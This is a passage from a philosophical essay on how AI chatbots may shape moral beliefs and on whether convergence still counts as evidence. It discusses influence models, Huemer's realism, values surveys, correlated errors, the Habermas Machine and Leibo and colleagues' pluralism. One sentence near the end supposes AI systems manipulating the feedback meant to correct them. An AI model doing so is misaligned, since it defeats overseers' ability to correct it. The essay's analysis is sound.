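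| AI with a fixed leaning, no pull from tradition (b = 0) | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Without any pull from tradition, both communities reach 60 however small a is, but they take longer when the AI influence is weaker. The remaining distance halves about every 14 rounds when a is 0.05 and about every 693 rounds when a is 0.001.

The same thing happens if tradition slowly changes. Tradition is fixed in the table, but in reality children learn their parents' generation's practices as tradition. If c moves 2% of the way towards x in each round, both communities still end up at 60, although the remaining distance eventually halves only about every 150 rounds. In this model, local tradition preserves a lasting difference only if something other than current practice, such as a sacred text, keeps the tradition in place.

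The endpoint depends on the ratio of a to b, so an experiment that measures how far one conversation moves people can't show how much AI will matter in the long run. A tiny unopposed effect can eventually move people further than a large one that their neighbors constantly correct.

The model leaves out conformity, argument and people's own experience, and it describes only averages. When both communities reach 60% support for telling, their averages match, but 40% of the people in each still don't support it. Someone who compared only the averages would report convergence even though most of the moral disagreement remained.

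### Agreement that people would reach

The argument applies most directly to actual agreement. Idealized convergence is hypothetical, so chatbots cannot bring it about by persuading people. But AI can affect what a procedure like Yudkowsky's would produce.

Such a procedure has to start from the values of real people. If it started in 2046, AI would have influenced those values for more than twenty years. Ideal reflection might remove that influence. With more knowledge, a woman would learn that a chatbot had reworded her brother's letters, and she could reconsider the opinion she had formed from them. But if reflection is path-dependent, she might reach different conclusions from different starting points and find each convincing. Designers could start from a record of people's values from before chatbots, but that would give no say to anyone born later and would ignore anything people had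 since learned with AI's help.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as good reflection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal and technological progress* that communities differ over what makes an argument convincing. Some rely on repeated experiments, while others look to sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. If people get used to chatbots that answer moral questions by listing considerations on each side, they may come to see this as careful thought and build it into their ideal of reflection. Yudkowsky's version also imagines people growing up together for longer, so its designers would have to decide whether those imagined people have AI companions.

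In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI carries out the extrapolation. The language models that researchers have tested misjudge even the morals people hold now, especially outside the West, and researchers know this only because they can compare the models' estimates with surveys. A far more capable system might make smaller errors, but researchers couldn't check this the same way, because they can't survey people who have reflected for a thousand years.

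### Correction towards moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If people can recognize such truths, even imperfectly, AI influence might not matter in the long run. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history shows people converging on moral truths. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer calls the direction of these changes liberal, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion.

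Huemer doubts that genes or cultural accident can explain this trend. Attitudes to race in the United States changed too fast for natural selection to explain. The changes also fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries and have affected nearly every society. He compares ethics to astronomy, where early societies also disagreed widely and experts in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree. He adds that liberal beliefs don't look like products of bias, because they go against people's tendency to favor their own group.

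Antirealists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think, can explain much of the convergence by common causes. Campaigns against slavery and racism influenced one another and the campaigns for women's rights. Countries copied, pressured and negotiated with each other, as they did over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Many countries also became richer and faced similar problems. People had argued against slavery long before abolition, but the campaign succeeded only once wage labor offered a workable alternative. A demand for consistency can also explain some of the convergence, since someone who claims a right for herself will find it awkward to deny the same right to people like her.

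AI would be another common cause of moral convergence. If every country moved towards the same norms while its people consulted the same few models, that convergence would be poor evidence of moral truth, even if Huemer is right about the abolition of slavery.

Huemer's own standards support the worry about circularity. He grants that moral beliefs would be discredited if a capricious hypnotist had implanted them. He also rejects as bootstrapping any attempt to use beliefs a culture produced to show that the culture is good at finding moral truth. The same objection applies to a company that judges its chatbot by beliefs the chatbot helped produce. Unlike a capricious hypnotist, a chatbot learned from centuries of human argument and can give reasons. It might even speed up the discovery of moral truths, but a realist who says so needs evidence other than its users coming to agree with it.

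Realism also doesn't imply that correction is quick. Huemer expects convergence to take centuries or even millennia. In the two-community model, suppose truth lies at 90 and has a pull of 0.05, the same as the AI's. The community whose tradition is at 20 then settles at 42 instead of 30, but the AI still has a fifth of the total pull. The AI's influence disappears only if its pull ends while the pull of truth continues.

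### Whether values were already converging

Surveys show that national values diverged overall in the four decades before chatbots. The World Values Survey asked 40 questions about values in each of its seven rounds between 1981 and 2022, and 76 countries took part in at least two rounds. On 27 of the 40 questions, differences between countries tended to grow. The largest increases were on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Over the same period, the values of geographically close countries became more alike.

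This is a problem for Huemer but doesn't refute him. Countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Huemer could say that Hong Kong is changing in the same way but more slowly. That wouldn't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more, or why African and Asian averages stayed fairly stable on the questions where countries diverged most. However, those questions mostly concern sexuality, family and death, while Huemer's best cases are slavery and war, and he is describing change over centuries, not decades.

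The surveys also provide a rough baseline for AI's influence. National values had been diverging, so if they now began to converge quickly, AI would be one possible cause. An end to the divergence would be much weaker evidence of AI's influence, because the divergence had already slowed. Among the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

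### Print, schools and missions

Other technologies and institutions influenced moral beliefs before AI did. Printers chose what to publish, schools taught children what to admire, and missionaries told whole peoples that their customs were wicked. A nurse who learned from a textbook that patients deserve the truth can keep that view after she finds out who wrote the book, as long as she can defend it. If outside influence were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit almost all beliefs, including the belief that AI's influence is a problem.

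This reply is right about individual beliefs, but it doesn't remove the circularity. A missionary society would have been mistaken to cite its converts' faith as independent support for its doctrine, however good the doctrine was. The comparison with earlier influences mainly suggests that past agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed.

AI's influence could become more concentrated than that of printers, schools and missions. These often contradicted one another, although some empires imposed one school system on many peoples. A company that revises a popular chatbot can, within days, change the advice people receive in a hundred countries. One advantage of this concentration is that testers can put the same moral question to a handful of models far more easily than they could have interviewed every village priest.

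Shared influence also makes people's errors correlated, so that they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians can calculate how many independent opinions a group is worth. If n people have equally reliable opinions and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of their opinions is only as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. A thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 are worth about 91 independent people. At 0.1 they are worth about 10, and so are a million people. If much of that correlation comes from one chatbot, its users' agreement provides far less evidence than their numbers suggest.

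The formula assumes a correct answer, so it applies to moral questions only if realists are right that they have one. People who value agreement because it makes shared rules legitimate have more reason to worry about concentrated influence itself. They would ask who had the power to influence so many others, and whether anyone had agreed to it.

Human errors were never fully independent, even without AI. In experiments described by Guilbeault and colleagues, large groups that had no contact with each other invented surprisingly similar systems of categories for unfamiliar things. Weak biases that people share help predict which systems the groups arrive at. Isolated societies could likewise agree on a moral norm because they share a bias. AI would make this worse mainly by spreading the same errors among cultures whose errors used to differ. It is hard to say how much worse, because the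 best-known comparison of models from different companies hardly covers moral questions.

### AI as a mediator

AI might also improve the conditions under which people reach agreement. If so, agreement reached with AI's help could have more authority than agreement reached without it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence. It introduces the Habermas Machine, a system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas that writes statements a divided group might accept.

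Each member of a small group first writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members then rank statements themselves, criticize the winner, and rank a set of revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

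The study's 5,734 participants generally preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The share who preferred them was more than 56%, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Tessler and colleagues repeated the study with a representative British sample, and separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. This could mean that the better arguments persuaded people, or that the AI mediator favoured one side.

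Participants can limit the AI's influence by criticizing and rejecting what it writes, but they can rank only the statements that the system shows them. The researchers also trained both models on people's rankings and ratings from earlier rounds, which rewards statements that people like, whether they like them for being fair or for being pleasantly vague.

The designers' choices also affect which statement wins. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system that compared several rules for combining preferences. One rule gave everyone's preferences equal weight, and another considered only the most dissatisfied person. Suppose five relatives rate two statements out of 10. Four give "tell him now" a 9 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give "ask him what he wants to know" a 6. The equal-weight rule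 picks the first statement, with an average of 7.4 against 6. The other rule picks the second, because its lowest rating is 6 instead of 1. Both results could pass for the family's common ground. Someone still has to choose the rule, but Tessler and colleagues see that choice as a transparent way to control whose views count, which is an improvement on a chatbot that weighs opinions in some unknown way.

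*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) shares several researchers with the original study and discusses its results, so it is not an independent test. It also summarizes two critiques. Volpe (2025) argues that a system designed to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas never proposed that people should structure a discussion to end in agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the system's training data, its target and its method of combining views all contain judgments about what deliberation is for. *Agora* (2026) reports a related concern that using language models to summarize public opinion could concentrate the power to interpret it. Its system uses AI characters to teach people how to find consensus and leaves the collective decision to them.

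Other designs give AI a larger role. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in AI-mediated deliberation still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how much they can take part. Representatives would let far more people take part, but would weaken the check that makes the Habermas Machine's influence easier to defend. The more a representative decides without asking the person it represents, the more its agreements depend on a prediction of what that person would have accepted, as idealized convergence does.

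### Managing disagreement instead

Leibo and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they don't aim for agreement on values. In their 2025 paper, they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry, and suggest that AI safety can likewise do without the axiom of convergence. Their guiding image comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge, multicolored quilt.

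The ways of settling conflicts that they credit with holding societies together include courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The losing side in a lawsuit may obey the judge because it accepts the court's authority, fears the police or finds obedience convenient, and it doesn't have to change its mind. Leibo and colleagues apply this to AI through four principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** AI systems should know more about the setting they work in, such as the region, people's roles and local customs.
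- **Community customization:** Communities should shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over the systems.

A hospital chatbot in one town might then leave the news to the family, while one in another town answers the patient directly. A national law could still require both to answer any patient who asks. In the two-community model, a chatbot customized to match local tradition would leave the communities at 20 and 80, the same endpoints as without AI. But it would also make reform harder by pulling people back whenever they moved away from tradition.

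Leibo and colleagues' case against the axiom is not conclusive. They cite disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think, but no society has ever had ideal conditions, so these disagreements don't show what would happen under such conditions. They do say that convergence should be studied empirically and that their own axiom is a choice. They are less cautious about facts, where they also decline to assume that people will converge. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement among astronomers, and they themselves distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

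Leibo and colleagues also oversimplify the opposing view. Yudkowsky allowed for several endpoints and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Leibo and colleagues' earlier theory of appropriateness also cited the Habermas Machine, alongside Yudkowsky's essay, as an example of the view they reject. But the machine searches for a statement that most of a group will accept on one question, which is closer to the compromises they recommend.

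A more serious objection is that a peaceful arrangement can be unjust. Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that methods for managing conflict can be good or bad whatever norms a community holds. They add that societies may defend some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, on practical grounds. This answer is mostly about stability. A patient who dies without learning his diagnosis doesn't start a conflict, so a society that looks only for conflict would find nothing to fix.

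The proposal also doesn't escape AI's influence. A town's chatbot would learn its norms from residents who had partly learned theirs from the chatbot, so the circle would reappear on a smaller scale. In case AI systems become able to manipulate the feedback meant to correct them, Leibo and colleagues recommend building decentralized feedback mechanisms that grow stronger under attempted manipulation, but they don't explain how. They also allow many local systems to run on one general model whose provider sets the basic safety rules. Any moral leaning in that model that survived customization would then be present in every community. Sharing authority among users, platforms and regulators would help correct that leaning only if they didn't all rely on the same model for advice.
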